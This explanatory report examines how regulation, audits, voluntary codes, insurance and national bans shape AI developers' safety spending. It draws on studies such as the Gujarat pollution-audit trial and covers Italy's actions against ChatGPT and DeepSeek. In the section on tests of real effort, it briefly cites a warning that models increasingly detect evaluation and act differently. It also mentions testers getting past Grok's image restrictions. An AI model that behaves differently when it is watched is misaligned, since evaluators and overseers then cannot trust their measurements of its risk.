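# How outside pressure changes what AI developers do about safety

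## How outside pressure reaches an AI developer, and what counts as real safety effort

A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, train and release the most advanced AI models. They also do most of the work of making those models safe. They test for dangerous abilities, train models to refuse harmful requests, guard the model files against theft, and decide when a product is ready for sale. This work takes money and time that a developer could spend on improving its product, and outsiders can't see most of it. Governments, rivals, customers, employees and independent testers therefore press developers to do more.

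Outside pressure on a firm occurs when someone outside its management penalizes unsafe conduct, or might do so. The term also covers findings that outsiders present to the firm, even when no penalty is attached. A developer may respond with real safety effort, which is work that lowers the chance or size of harm, or with performative compliance, which satisfies the letter of a demand, or the audience, but leaves the risk unchanged.

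Performative compliance is also called safety-washing. The word is modeled on "greenwashing", which Jay Westerveld coined for hotel notices asking guests to reuse their towels for the sake of the environment; he concluded that the hotels were often after profit. Writers on AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, adapted the word as their subject attracted money and attention and looking safe became valuable. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) brought the term into research. It found that many tests sold as measures of AI safety mostly track a model's general capability, so a developer could present an ordinary improvement as a safety gain. But a self-interested motive does not by itself make an effort fake. Guests who reuse their towels probably do save some water, whatever the hotel's motive.

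### Who presses, and through which channels

Governments have the widest choice of tools. They can pass laws, sue, fine, cancel contracts, or impose market-access restrictions, which are orders that bar a product from a country or a class of customers. Business customers can demand assurances before they sign, and ordinary users can leave or go to court. Staff also count as a source of outside pressure because they are outside management, and they can resign, talk to journalists or report to a regulator. Third-party evaluators, organisations that test a developer's models or examine its safety practices, usually cannot punish anyone, but they can uncover information. Rivals can push a developer towards stronger safeguards by publishing stricter ones of their own, which makes the developer's lack of them conspicuous, or towards weaker ones by skipping testing and getting to market first.

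Outside pressure reaches a firm's decisions through five channels. The most familiar is the expected penalty, the size of a fine or damages award multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. The threat of a law or lawsuit works the same way, discounted for the chance that it never arrives. A ban also costs the developer its sales for as long as it lasts, separately from any fine, though the developer can usually end that loss by fixing whatever the regulator objected to. Reputation acts more slowly and is harder to put a figure on. It matters to customers and also to recruits, since skilled researchers can choose where they work and some care how an employer behaves.

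Another channel is information. When an evaluator shows a developer a flaw it had missed, the developer may fix it for its own reasons, even if it faces no new penalty for leaving the flaw in place. The last channel is a burden that rivals also bear. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the risks of general-purpose AI, notes that a developer that delays a release for testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. A rule that also binds those competitors removes that risk, so a developer might welcome the rule even after refusing to take the same step alone.

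### When safety work pays

A simple model shows how the channels connect. Let *p*₀ be the yearly chance of a serious incident without some safety measure, *p*₁ the chance with it, *L* the part of the loss that falls on the firm, and *c* the yearly price of the measure. A firm that only counts money buys the measure when

(*p*₀ − *p*₁) × *L* > *c*.

In an invented example, a safety measure costs a firm $10m a year and cuts the annual chance of a serious incident from 5% to 4%. If the firm would bear $500m of the loss, the expected saving is $5m a year (1% of $500m), less than the measure costs. If the firm would bear $2bn, the expected saving is $20m a year, twice the cost. The firm breaks even if it would bear $1bn. This calculation leaves out losses that fall on others. If the incident would cost the world $5bn, the measure is worth $50m a year to everyone together, but a firm that bears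 a tenth of the loss will still turn it down.

Penalties, lost markets and reputational damage all raise *L*. Information changes the firm's estimates of the probabilities. Suppose an evaluator shows the firm that the true chance of an incident is 10% and that the measure would reduce it to 7%. The expected saving is then $15m even at the lower loss of $500m, so the firm buys the measure without any outside threat. Imposing the same cost on rivals lowers *c*. If $6m of the $10m cost is sales lost to a competitor that ships while the firm is still testing, a rule that makes the competitor test too reduces the cost to $4m. That is below the original $5m saving, so the firm again buys the measure.

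The best recent evidence on whether people inside firms reason this way comes from *The Perils of Agency* (Lee, He and colleagues, 2026), a study based on interviews with 35 developers at IBM. Each developer worked on an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself over many steps using tools such as a browser or code. The researchers asked them to rank five risks relevant to their own product and explain the order. Developers ranked risks higher when they threatened the agent's performance, its adoption by users, the safety of live systems, a client's needs or regulatory compliance. They ranked job losses and users' privacy lower. They were reluctant to act when a fix made the product less valuable, clashed with the timetable or seemed to be someone else's job.

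These findings come from one company, IBM, which does not compete to build the most powerful models. They also rely on interviewees' accounts of their own priorities, but speaking to a researcher would probably make people sound more public-spirited, and these interviewees still put the product first. Many of the available safeguards restricted the agent's freedom, which customers were paying for, so the cost of a safeguard includes lost product value. The interviewees also had no reliable way to tell whether a safeguard had worked, so a firm in their position has to guess at *p*₀ − *p*₁.

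The model leaves out that founders and staff may care about harm for its own sake, and a firm run by such people will buy safety measures that fail the model's cost-benefit test. Another omission works in the opposite direction and may matter more, because a company can lose no more than it owns. For a large enough catastrophe, *L* stops growing at the value of the firm, however many people are hurt, and no fine can raise it further.

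### Why a firm may buy the document

So far, the only measure a firm could buy has been one that works. Now suppose, again with invented numbers, that the $2bn loss consists of $500m in repairs and lost customers and $1.5bn in penalties, and that a regulator will waive the penalties for any firm that has a suitable risk assessment. Writing the assessment costs $1m and does not change the chance of an incident.

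| What the firm buys | Chance of an incident | Expected yearly loss | Price | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5% | $100m | $0 | $100m |
| The safety measure | 4% | $80m | $10m | $90m |
| The document | 5% | $25m | $1m | $26m |
| Both | 4% | $20m | $11m | $31m |

The document alone is by far the cheapest choice. It also removes the financial reason to buy the safety measure. With the penalties gone, the firm again bears $500m, and the measure again saves $5m for $10m. Before the regulator accepted documents, the same firm would have bought the measure.

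*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) gives a general economic account of what happens when an employer wants several things from a worker but can measure only some of them. Its leading example is paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics expected teachers to drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing. Similarly, factory workers paid by the piece may make more pieces of worse quality, or neglect the machines they use.

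The reasoning is easiest to see in a simple case of their model. A worker divides effort between two tasks, *t*₁ and *t*₂, and the personal cost *C* depends only on the total. The employer pays α₁ and α₂ for each unit of effort on the two tasks. The worker then chooses the efforts that make

α₁*t*₁ + α₂*t*₂ − *C*(*t*₁ + *t*₂)

as large as possible. An hour costs the worker the same wherever it goes, so it goes to the task that pays more, and if α₂ is even slightly higher than α₁ the other task gets nothing. The employer cannot easily put this right by paying more for a badly measured task. A noisy measure turns pay into a lottery, and a cautious worker wants compensation for playing it. Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that rewards for one activity should get weaker as competing activities get harder to measure, and that in some cases a flat wage is best, because it leaves alone whatever good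 work people do unprompted.

Holmstrom and Milgrom were writing about employment, but their argument applies by analogy to AI, with a regulator as the employer and a developer as the worker. A regulator can easily see whether a risk assessment exists, but can hardly tell whether engineers spent the month looking for flaws. If the two tasks compete for hours and budget, pressure to produce the assessment takes both away from the search for flaws. But the tasks may not compete. If a risk assessment has to report test results, somebody must run the tests first, so rewarding the document also encourages the work. Much of the disagreement over whether disclosure rules do any good is about which of these descriptions fits a particular rule.

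*Engaged AI Governance* (2026), a study of compliance work inside a firm, gives some evidence for the pessimistic description. In a workshop, practitioners placed 14 compliance strategies on a grid of impact against effort. They rated telling users that they are dealing with an AI, and keeping humans in oversight, as high in impact and low in effort. They rated performance testing high in both. They put technical documentation, data governance and formal risk management in the "Money Pit", the corner of the grid for high effort and low impact. The study concludes that staff deal only superficially with requirements they see as serving auditors. These are the practitioners' own opinions, and a document that seems useless to its writer may be useful to an outside reader. But the practitioners also decide how carefully to write the documents, so their opinions may affect how useful the documents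 are.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also found that an employer should give the easily measured tasks to one person and the rest to another. A developer can do something similar by having a compliance office write the filings while safety engineers do the testing. This protects the engineers' time, but management could still cut their budget if it sees that the compliance office is the department that satisfies the regulator.

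### Who pays for safety in the supply chain

The calculations above treat the developer as a single firm facing a single loss. But many people use an AI model through another company's product, and that company takes much of the blame when something goes wrong. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, a paper from the Bulgarian research institute INSAIT, Tsoy (2026) works out how this affects spending on safety.

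Tsoy models one developer, which he calls the provider, and several competing firms that build on its AI model. In his example, the firms are travel agencies with customer-service chatbots, and only the agencies suffer when a chatbot gives someone bad legal advice. The provider first decides how much to spend on safety training. Each firm then bargains with it over an access fee, adds its own safety training, and chooses how much to sell. More training reduces accidents, with diminishing returns. Tsoy also assumes that access to AI does not let one firm drive the others out of business, and that regulators enforce their rules perfectly.

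Under these assumptions each downstream firm aims at a target level of safety, *k*ₘ, and tops up whatever the provider has supplied. If the provider spends *n*, which is worth *n*^ρ to the firm (ρ is below 1 because general training only partly carries over to a specific use), the firm adds

*k* = max(0, *k*ₘ − *n*^ρ).

The target rises with the cost of accidents and falls with the price of safety training.

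Competition has two effects on safety. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes sales from its rivals, so each firm spends more on safety than would maximise the profits of the industry as a whole. But competition also reduces every firm's profits, which leaves less to protect, so fiercer competition can lower the total amount of safety in the finished product. The provider earns money from safety only through access fees, and bargaining gives it only part of the value it creates. The downstream firms would together be willing to pay it to do more, but each bargains alone, so the payment does not happen and the provider may underinvest.

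Tsoy then compares remedies. A minimum safety level for downstream products changes nothing if it is below the target firms already aim for. Above that target it raises safety, until it becomes so strict that firms give up on AI. Audits that hold the provider to a minimum never lower total safety, but the top-up formula implies that they may fail to raise it. Suppose, to use invented figures, that firms aim for 100 units of safety, the provider supplies 40 and each firm adds 60. If an audit raises the provider's contribution to 70, each firm cuts its own to 30, and the product is no safer than before, although an assessment of the provider alone would show a large improvement.

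Higher fines for accidents raise the target, and therefore total safety, but lower profits. Subsidies raise both safety and profits, but someone has to fund them. Tsoy also considers making the provider liable. If the law merely moves part of the existing liability from the downstream firms to the provider, safety spending does not change, because the provider recovers the money through higher fees. Additional liability can raise or lower safety spending, and it helps most when training can prevent the accidents.

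An earlier paper, *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025), also models a general-purpose developer upstream of specialist firms. It finds that a low safety floor for the specialists alone can make products less safe than no floor at all. The developer knows that the specialists must reach the floor whatever it does, so it cuts its own safety spending and leaves them to make up the difference. In one worked example with three specialists, two of the three products became less safe. Setting floors for both parties removes the effect and can leave both better off than with no regulation, since each can count on the other to do its share. The mechanism is again shared costs, but between business partners rather than rivals. Tsoy finds no such backfiring and attributes the earlier result to simplified costs and the absence of downstream competition.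 The disagreement remains unresolved because neither paper tests its model against data.

Both papers suggest that a penalty on the company nearest the customer will not reliably reach the developer. How far this applies to the most serious risks is doubtful, because Tsoy analyses only lower-impact errors, such as toxic replies or unqualified advice, and excludes catastrophes. His assumption of perfect enforcement matters just as much, because it rules out the $1m document. The model predicts how much safety firms would buy if nothing else satisfied the regulator.

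### Five tests of real effort

A developer's safety effort is harder to judge because people mean different things by safety, and the companies have a large say in what it means. *What is Safety?* (De, Lima and Zou, 2026) examines 75 documents from the websites of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, collected up to July 2025 by searching for seven words, including harm, trust and accountability. The documents were policy and similar updates, help and research pages, and opinion pieces. In them, the companies spread responsibility for safety across developers, users, governments and civil society, but were vague about who would answer for an actual harm. They asked for limited regulation; Anthropic wanted it "as surgical as possible", and Google advised governments to be cautious about changing liability law. All three described safety as a process that continues after release.

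De and colleagues set out to criticise corporate power, and their method is interpretive, so another reader might take some of these passages more kindly. The study also does not compare what the companies wrote with what they did. It may be true that nobody can finish making a model safe in a laboratory, but if the process has no end, a developer can never visibly fail to complete it. Outsiders therefore need a standard that the developer did not set to judge its safety work.

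The obvious yardstick would be harm itself, and it is nearly useless. Serious incidents are rare. To tell a yearly chance of 5% from one of 4%, an observer would need records covering thousands of company-years. Judgement has to rest on indirect signs, and five of them are useful:

1. Outsiders measure changed behaviour. The model refuses requests it used to grant, or a known attack stops working, and somebody other than the developer has checked.
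2. The firm bore a cost, such as a delayed launch, lost customers, or staff and computing power taken off other work.
3. The change lasted after the attention had moved on.
4. The effort went beyond what anyone had demanded or could easily see.
5. The firm let someone examine it who was free to report against it.

Each of these can mislead. Measured behaviour is the most direct evidence, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that models increasingly detect when they are being tested and act differently, and that failing to find a risk does not show that the risk is low. Cost is a good sign of sincerity but a poor sign of results, since a firm can spend $10m on something useless and fix a dangerous bug in an afternoon. It is also easy to promise to bear a cost later. A pledge to pause training or release if safeguards are not ready, for instance, costs the developer nothing until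 it applies. Outsiders find it hard to credit effort they cannot see, and usually learn of it through staff or an evaluator with unusual access.

The fifth test also makes the others believable. An evaluator who depends on the developer for access or for the next contract has reasons to be gentle, and an experiment with pollution auditors in India showed how much that can distort a report. Being free to report against the firm therefore means being able to publish bad news without asking permission or losing future work. The same expert review noted in February 2026 that there was no established way to validate, before a release, a developer's decision that the remaining risk was acceptable.

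An effort might pass all five tests without being a result of outside pressure, since firms often would have done the same thing anyway. The developers whom Lee and colleagues interviewed were already working on reliability because unreliable products do not sell, so a government that demanded reliability from them could have taken credit for work already under way. Timing is weak evidence of cause. A company can hold back an improvement it had already planned and announce it when a regulator calls. It can also act long before a law takes effect because it expects the law, so a change caused by pressure can appear to come before the pressure. Better evidence comes from comparing the firm with a similar one that faced no pressure, from a reversal once the pressure lifted, or from internal records of what the firm had planned beforehand. The firm's own explanation is weaker evidence than any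 of these, since a developer may want customers to believe it acted freely and regulators to believe it cooperated.

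## What audits, disclosure and regulatory threats did in older industries

The effects of outside pressure are easier to study in older industries than in AI. AI has only a handful of developers, and nobody has run an experiment that puts some of them under pressure and leaves the rest alone. Older industries have hundreds of similar plants, and inspectors can often measure the harm those plants do. Researchers have therefore been able to test whether audits, voluntary codes and threats make firms behave better. The history of insurance also offers some clues.

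### Auditors who worked for the plants

The one randomised trial comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996 the state has required plants with high pollution potential to file a yearly environmental audit. The plant hires and pays a private audit firm, which visits three times a year, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the plant and to the regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The rules were strict on paper. An audit firm could keep a client for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could revoke the certificate of an auditor that cheated.

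Nobody involved trusted the audit results. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, but an honest one at a typical textile plant would have cost around 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the samples. The regulator thought the reports were too unreliable to act on and reviewed them only cursorily. Industry went to court to end the audits, arguing that the regulator never followed up on them, but lost.

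*Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment that the researchers ran with the regulator on 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. They assigned auditors at random to about half the plants, so that those plants could not choose a lenient one. A central fund paid each plant's auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the auditors' pay depended on how closely their figures matched the repeat readings, and ranged from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter of auditors to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

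The remaining plants stayed under the old rules, which still required audits, and both groups filed them at similar rates, around 70%. The experiment therefore compares audits under incentives to report honestly with audits under bad incentives, and any difference between the groups comes from the new terms. It cannot show how much the plants would have polluted without audits.

Under the old terms, auditors often reported illegal pollution as legal. For dust from boiler chimneys, they reported 93% of readings as within the legal limit, and 73% as between three-quarters of the limit and the limit. In the back-checks, 59% of readings were over the limit and only 19% were in that band. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as compliant. The new terms cut that share by about 80%, to roughly 5%. Audit firms that worked in both groups at once reported more pollution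 at the plants where the new terms applied, so the improvement did not come from better auditors joining the scheme.

The plants also polluted less. About six months after the last audit visits, a separate survey found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the group with the new terms than in the comparison group. One common measure of organic waste in water had a standard deviation of 203 milligrams per litre at plants whose waste water got no further treatment, so a fall of that size would be about 43 milligrams per litre, against a legal limit of 30. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group made the estimated fall larger. When Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1% of readings, it shrank to 0.11 standard deviations, though they give reasons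 to think the extreme readings were genuine.

The share of readings within the legal limit hardly rose, because the cuts in pollution came from the worst polluters. This is probably because of how the regulator enforced the limit. It warned of closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit by less than half, but in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit. Plants with small violations rarely faced either action, even when the violations were reported honestly, so they had little reason to fix them. Better information reduced pollution in Gujarat because the regulator was already willing to shut plants down.

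The researchers introduced the reforms together, so they cannot say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus had an effect of its own, but they did not randomise its timing. They also warn that over a longer period the back-checkers might start colluding with the auditors.

AI developers often choose their own evaluators and sometimes pay them. Paying evaluators centrally and having an outside party assign them could carry over to AI fairly directly, since neither depends on measuring anything. Reassigning evaluators every year probably would not, because an evaluator needs time to learn a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues make the same point about financial auditors, who may need to stay with a client for more than a year.

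Back-checks are harder to copy in AI. In Gujarat, two teams could sample the same chimney by the same method and compare the result with a limit in milligrams. If two AI evaluators disagree about whether a model could help someone build a weapon, they may have used different tests, and there is no settled standard for deciding which is right. Back-checks would work better for narrow findings, such as whether a known attack still gets past a model's safeguards.

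### Promises with and without a regulator behind them

Unlike the compulsory audits in Gujarat, the American chemical industry's Responsible Care programme was voluntary. The industry's main trade body, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted it in October 1989. Earlier in the decade, an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. Most people did not distinguish between chemical companies, so careful firms also suffered when a careless one had an accident. Large companies therefore had a reason to want every firm to improve.

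Every member of the association had to sign up to ten principles and six codes, which together contained more than 100 management practices. The codes covered procedures and left results to the firm. A member had to keep reducing its waste, for example, but set its own target and could in principle comply by using less office paper. Each firm assessed its own progress once a year, and no outsider had to verify the assessment. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members but had never expelled one for falling short.

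King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, published in 2000, checked the programme against ten years of pollution data from 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms. The data came from the Toxic Release Inventory, to which American plants must report their emissions by law. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counts for far more than a pound of rubbing alcohol. They then scored each plant by the difference

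*RE* = *E* − *E*\*,

where *E* is the plant's actual emissions and *E*\* is the amount they would predict for a plant of its size in the same sector and year. After standardising these differences, they averaged them across each firm's plants, giving larger plants more weight. A positive score means that a firm is dirtier than its peers.

Firms were more likely to be members when the programme began if they were dirtier, larger, better known or in a dirtier part of the industry. Members then improved no faster than non-members. Some estimates suggest that they improved more slowly, but this result is no longer statistically significant once the analysis allows for fixed differences between firms, and King and Lenox advise caution about it.

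A code without sanctions can attract poor performers because they have the most to gain from it, a problem economists call adverse selection. Membership makes firms look alike to outsiders, which King and Lenox call a "smoke screen". After an accident, a member can point to the code as evidence that it followed accepted practice, and a dirty firm is more likely to need that defence. Members can also skip the work the code requires, because nobody checks. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) adds the problem of free riding. The whole industry suffers when self-regulation fails, so each firm would rather leave the work of preventing that to the others.

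The members may have looked dirtier than they were because they reported their emissions more carefully than other firms. The code may also have improved things that the emissions data do not measure, such as worker safety or how customers handled chemicals.

Over the same ten years, the industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half. Non-members cut emissions faster after 1990, while members continued at about their old pace. King and Lenox suggest, as one explanation, that the programme drew critics' attention to the firms outside it. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), Lenox attributed the industry's long-run improvement mainly to public pressure and more efficient production. So outside pressure may well have reduced pollution even though the industry's official response to it made no visible difference. Public disclosure may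 have contributed, but the law required it of both members and non-members, so comparing the two groups cannot isolate its effect.

The American nuclear industry's code seems to have worked better. Its operators' association, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, inspected plants and was backed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The institute twice gave the commission its assessment of a plant, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox suggest that self-regulation may need sanctions from "informed outsiders" of this kind. They acknowledge that the nuclear industry also had fewer firms and less competition, which would have made cooperation easier anyway. The chemical industry moved some way in this direction. By 2002 it had a new management system and a mandatory security programme with third-party verification, according to the Duke Chronicle.

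AI developers are few, like nuclear operators, but they compete much harder. They also share a reputation. Their voluntary safety policies have the same main weakness as the chemical codes, because each developer largely sets its own targets. A weak AI code would be harder to expose than Responsible Care was. King and Lenox could test members' claims only because the law made every sizeable plant report the same quantities. No public register records how much risk each AI model creates, and even if one existed, there would be too few developers for this kind of statistical analysis.

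Other American plants made promises directly to a regulator. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003, some of which had committed to finding and correcting their own violations. Facilities were more likely to follow through when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and when they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of sanctions. Facilities with a poor compliance history, where such commitments were most needed, were less likely to follow through. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can make use of a firm's good intentions but cannot replace enforcement based on deterrence.

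The result on threats seems to conflict with the evidence from Gujarat, where fear of closure was the most likely reason for the cuts. But the regulator in Gujarat punished pollution itself, so a plant could escape only by polluting less or corrupting the audit. A firm that makes a pledge to escape a threat gets what it wants before it has to keep it, much like the firm that buys a $1m risk assessment to avoid $1.5bn in penalties.

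Selection may also explain part of the result. Firms that volunteered without any threat may already have intended to improve. If so, the threats did not make the other firms worse. This is hard to rule out because the facilities were not part of an experiment.

If this pattern holds for AI, voluntary commitments made to head off a law should achieve little unless someone checks that developers keep them. The finding about competitors probably also applies, since a developer loses less by keeping its commitments if regulators watch its rivals too. It is less clear what surveillance would involve. Clean air inspectors had permits and emission limits to enforce, but an AI inspector would often have to decide what counts as an adequate safeguard before judging whether a developer had one.

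### Insurers with their own money at risk

A Gujarat auditor lost nothing when a plant polluted, but an insurer has to pay when its client causes an accident that the policy covers. The insurer therefore has a financial reason to find out how careful the client is. Whether insurance makes clients safer is still disputed, because a firm that has passed its losses to an insurer has less reason to avoid them, a problem known as moral hazard.

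*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) collects cases where insurers succeeded or failed as regulators and tries to explain the difference. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurance business, so he has an interest in the answer, although he says the company did not fund the research. Some insurers have enforced private safety codes, audited their clients' risk management and paid for safety research. A few have lobbied for stricter regulation of the activities they cover. Others have underpriced risk to win customers, or encouraged clients to comply superficially and hide information that might be used against them in court.

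In Trout's account, insurance can make a client safer only if the client would otherwise take too little care. Firms often take too little care because they could not pay for the damage they might cause. Competitive pressure, the expectation of a government bailout and overconfidence can have the same effect. Insurers can improve safety most for catastrophes that hurt people outside the transaction. They can improve it less when a product hurts its own buyers or when losses are small, because the market already gives firms some reason to be careful.

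Compulsory insurance can give a firm that could not pay for a disaster a reason to buy safety measures. To use invented numbers, suppose a developer worth $2bn has a 0.5% yearly chance of causing a $10bn disaster, and a $10m safety measure would halve that chance. Without insurance, the developer can lose only its $2bn, so the measure saves it 0.25% of $2bn, or $5m a year, which is too little to justify buying it. Now suppose the law requires the developer to insure the full $10bn. Ignoring the insurer's costs and profit, a fair premium would be $50m a year without the measure and $25m with it. The $25m saving exceeds the measure's $10m price, so the developer buys it.

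This works only if the insurer can tell whether the developer has adopted the measure. Otherwise the premium stays at $50m either way, so the measure saves the developer nothing and the developer has less incentive to adopt it than it had without insurance. To counteract this moral hazard, insurers can monitor the client, set its premium according to its own risk, leave it to pay part of each loss, or refuse cover until it adopts certain safeguards. Trout argues that insurers' success depends on the type of client, risk and insurer, and on the structure of the insurance market.

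Trout argues that leading AI developers easily meet the first condition. They are racing for market share. Safety research costs a lot up front, and much of the benefit goes to competitors who can copy the results, so each developer does too little of it. A serious accident at one company would damage every developer's reputation, much as Bhopal hurt the reputation of all chemical makers. He also thinks that a young industry full of start-ups is prone to overconfidence.

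Most of the conditions insurers need to improve safety are missing for AI. Policies typically exclude catastrophic risks, where insurers could do the most good. Insurers also have no long record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate premiums, and no large group of similar clients across which to spread losses. Without good data, an insurer might have to rely on the developer's own documents, and its discounts would again reward good paperwork rather than safety.

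If insurers compete for the business, developers could also shop for the one that scrutinises them least, just as plants in Gujarat shopped for auditors. Trout proposes a law that would make this difficult. It would require the few major developers to insure against catastrophic harm, ideally through a single specialised insurer that they own jointly, known as a mutual. Each developer would then have a stake in preventing the others' accidents. The law would also ban pure captives, which are insurers owned by the one firm they cover, because a developer insured by its own subsidiary has not put anyone else's money at risk. Trout does not expect a mutual to form without government action, so his plan depends on a legislature being willing to impose the mandate.

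## Countries that blocked a product: ChatGPT and DeepSeek in Italy, Grok's image tool in 2026

Trout's insurance scheme would need a new law, but some regulators can already keep an AI product out of their country. That power is the closest thing in AI to shutting down a plant, and the regulator's willingness to do that is probably why honest audits reduced pollution in Gujarat. Italy's data-protection authority blocked ChatGPT in 2023 and the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek in 2025. Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, in January 2026 after people used it to undress others in photographs. OpenAI satisfied the Italian regulator within a month. DeepSeek replied that European law did not apply to it. xAI restricted its image tool several times, but testers still got past the restrictions.

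### ChatGPT in Italy, 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, when the company had no establishment in the European Union. According to PPC Land, a data breach on 20 March 2023 let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later Italy's privacy regulator, known as the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. A chatbot has to process what its users type in order to answer, so OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country.

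The Garante acted under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. According to the law firm Clifford Chance (2023), the Garante's two-page order listed several likely breaches. OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, and it lacked an adequate legal ground for training its models on that data. ChatGPT's answers were also sometimes wrong, and the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate. The European Audiovisual Observatory adds that OpenAI had no way of checking users' ages, although its terms reserved the service for people aged 13 and over.

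On 12 April the regulator set out its terms for lifting the order. The Garante's notice *ChatGPT: Italian SA to lift temporary limitation if OpenAI implements measures* (2023) gave OpenAI until the end of the month to:

- publish a notice explaining how ChatGPT uses personal data, and show it to Italian users before they sign up;
- ask new users in Italy to declare that they are over 18, and put existing users through an age gate that relies on the age they enter;
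- stop claiming that its contract with users entitles it to train on their data, and rely instead on their consent or on "legitimate interest", another ground that the GDPR recognises;
- give everyone, including people who have never used ChatGPT, a way to have false statements about them corrected, or deleted if correction is technically impossible;
- let non-users object to the use of their data, and users too if OpenAI chose to rely on legitimate interest.

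OpenAI also had until 15 May to run a publicity campaign in the Italian media about its use of personal data for training. It had until 31 May to submit a plan for a proper age-verification system, and until 30 September to have that system keep out children under 13 and teenagers without parental consent.

All of these conditions concerned privacy and age checks, not dangerous capabilities such as helping someone write malicious software or make a weapon. The case can show whether a block gets a developer to change its behavior, but not whether a block would make a developer test for the most serious risks.

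ChatGPT returned on 28 April, two days before the deadline. OpenAI had published an information page for users and non-users, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2023). The Decoder's *ChatGPT reinstated in Italy, but OpenAI still under review* (2023) reports that the company also let users keep their data out of training and offered an opt-out form. An OpenAI spokesman told the news agency ANSA that the company had "met or clarified" the regulator's concerns.

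Some of these changes were more substantial than others. People who opted out of training gained control they had lacked before. The change of legal ground required OpenAI to revise what it said about its training, but it could keep training on the same data. The Garante reserved the right to examine the new justification later. The age gate it had demanded would stop a 12-year-old only if the child entered their real age. European law already required much of this work, so OpenAI would probably have done some of it eventually, and the block most likely determined the timing.

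The Garante kept investigating after the service returned. In December 2024 it announced a €15m fine for training on personal data without an adequate legal basis and for failing to inform users properly. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024) called it the first GDPR fine over generative AI. OpenAI challenged the decision, and a court in Rome suspended it in March 2025 and annulled it on 18 March 2026, as Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) reports. The court's reasoning, published that May, was procedural. It held that Italy had no competence to judge OpenAI, and did not clear the company of the alleged violations.

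OpenAI changed ChatGPT within four weeks of the block, before the Garante had finished its investigation. The fine came about twenty months later, and a court overturned it. The outcomes differed partly because the two penalties give a company different incentives. OpenAI could end the block by meeting the conditions, but a company owes a fine for past conduct even if it behaves well afterwards, so its best response may be to fight the fine in court.

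### DeepSeek in Italy, 2025

Millions of people downloaded DeepSeek's chatbot within days of its worldwide release in January 2025. Italy's data protection regulator, the Garante, asked the two Chinese companies behind it for information and gave them 20 days to answer. They replied in two days, according to Lewis Silkin (2025). They said that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The Garante (2025) called this reply entirely unsatisfactory. On 30 January, the day the reply arrived, the regulator ordered the companies to stop processing Italian users' data and opened an investigation.

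DeepSeek's argument that it didn't operate in Italy looks weak legally, because the GDPR also covers foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU. But the ban was hard to enforce, because DeepSeek was unlikely to take its own service offline in Italy as OpenAI had done with ChatGPT. Xataka On's *Italy Blocks DeepSeek* reported after the order that the service was still accessible and that nobody knew how the regulator would enforce the ban.

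The DeepSeek order also had different terms from the one against ChatGPT. The Garante had imposed a temporary limit on OpenAI, then listed conditions for lifting it. D'Ottavio's *The Garante imposes a definitive limitation on the processing* describes the limit on DeepSeek as definitive from the start. ECC-Net Italia, a consumer advice centre, has written that the service returned after DeepSeek made commitments on data protection, but that claim needs caution until a decision by the Garante confirms it.

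DeepSeek did make commitments to another Italian regulator. In June 2025 the competition and consumer authority, the AGCM, began investigating whether the company had failed to warn users about hallucinations, which are false statements that chatbots present as fact. It closed the case in January 2026 in return for binding promises (Reuters, *Italy closes probe into DeepSeek after commitments*, 2026). DeepSeek agreed to put a permanent warning in Italian below the chat window and to give people clearer information before they start using the service. It also promised to invest in technology that reduces hallucinations, although the AGCM (2026) accepts that current technology cannot prevent them entirely.

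DeepSeek also committed to translating its terms and conditions into Italian, according to the advertising-law network GALA. A year earlier the company had claimed that it did not operate in Italy. It may have cooperated this time because the AGCM asked for so little. The authority closed the case without finding an infringement or imposing a fine, and reached similar settlements with the French developer Mistral and the Turkish company that runs the chatbot Nova AI. DeepSeek had 120 days to comply before it risked a penalty, according to The Next Web's *Italy’s antitrust authority closes probes into DeepSeek, Mistral, and Nova AI*.

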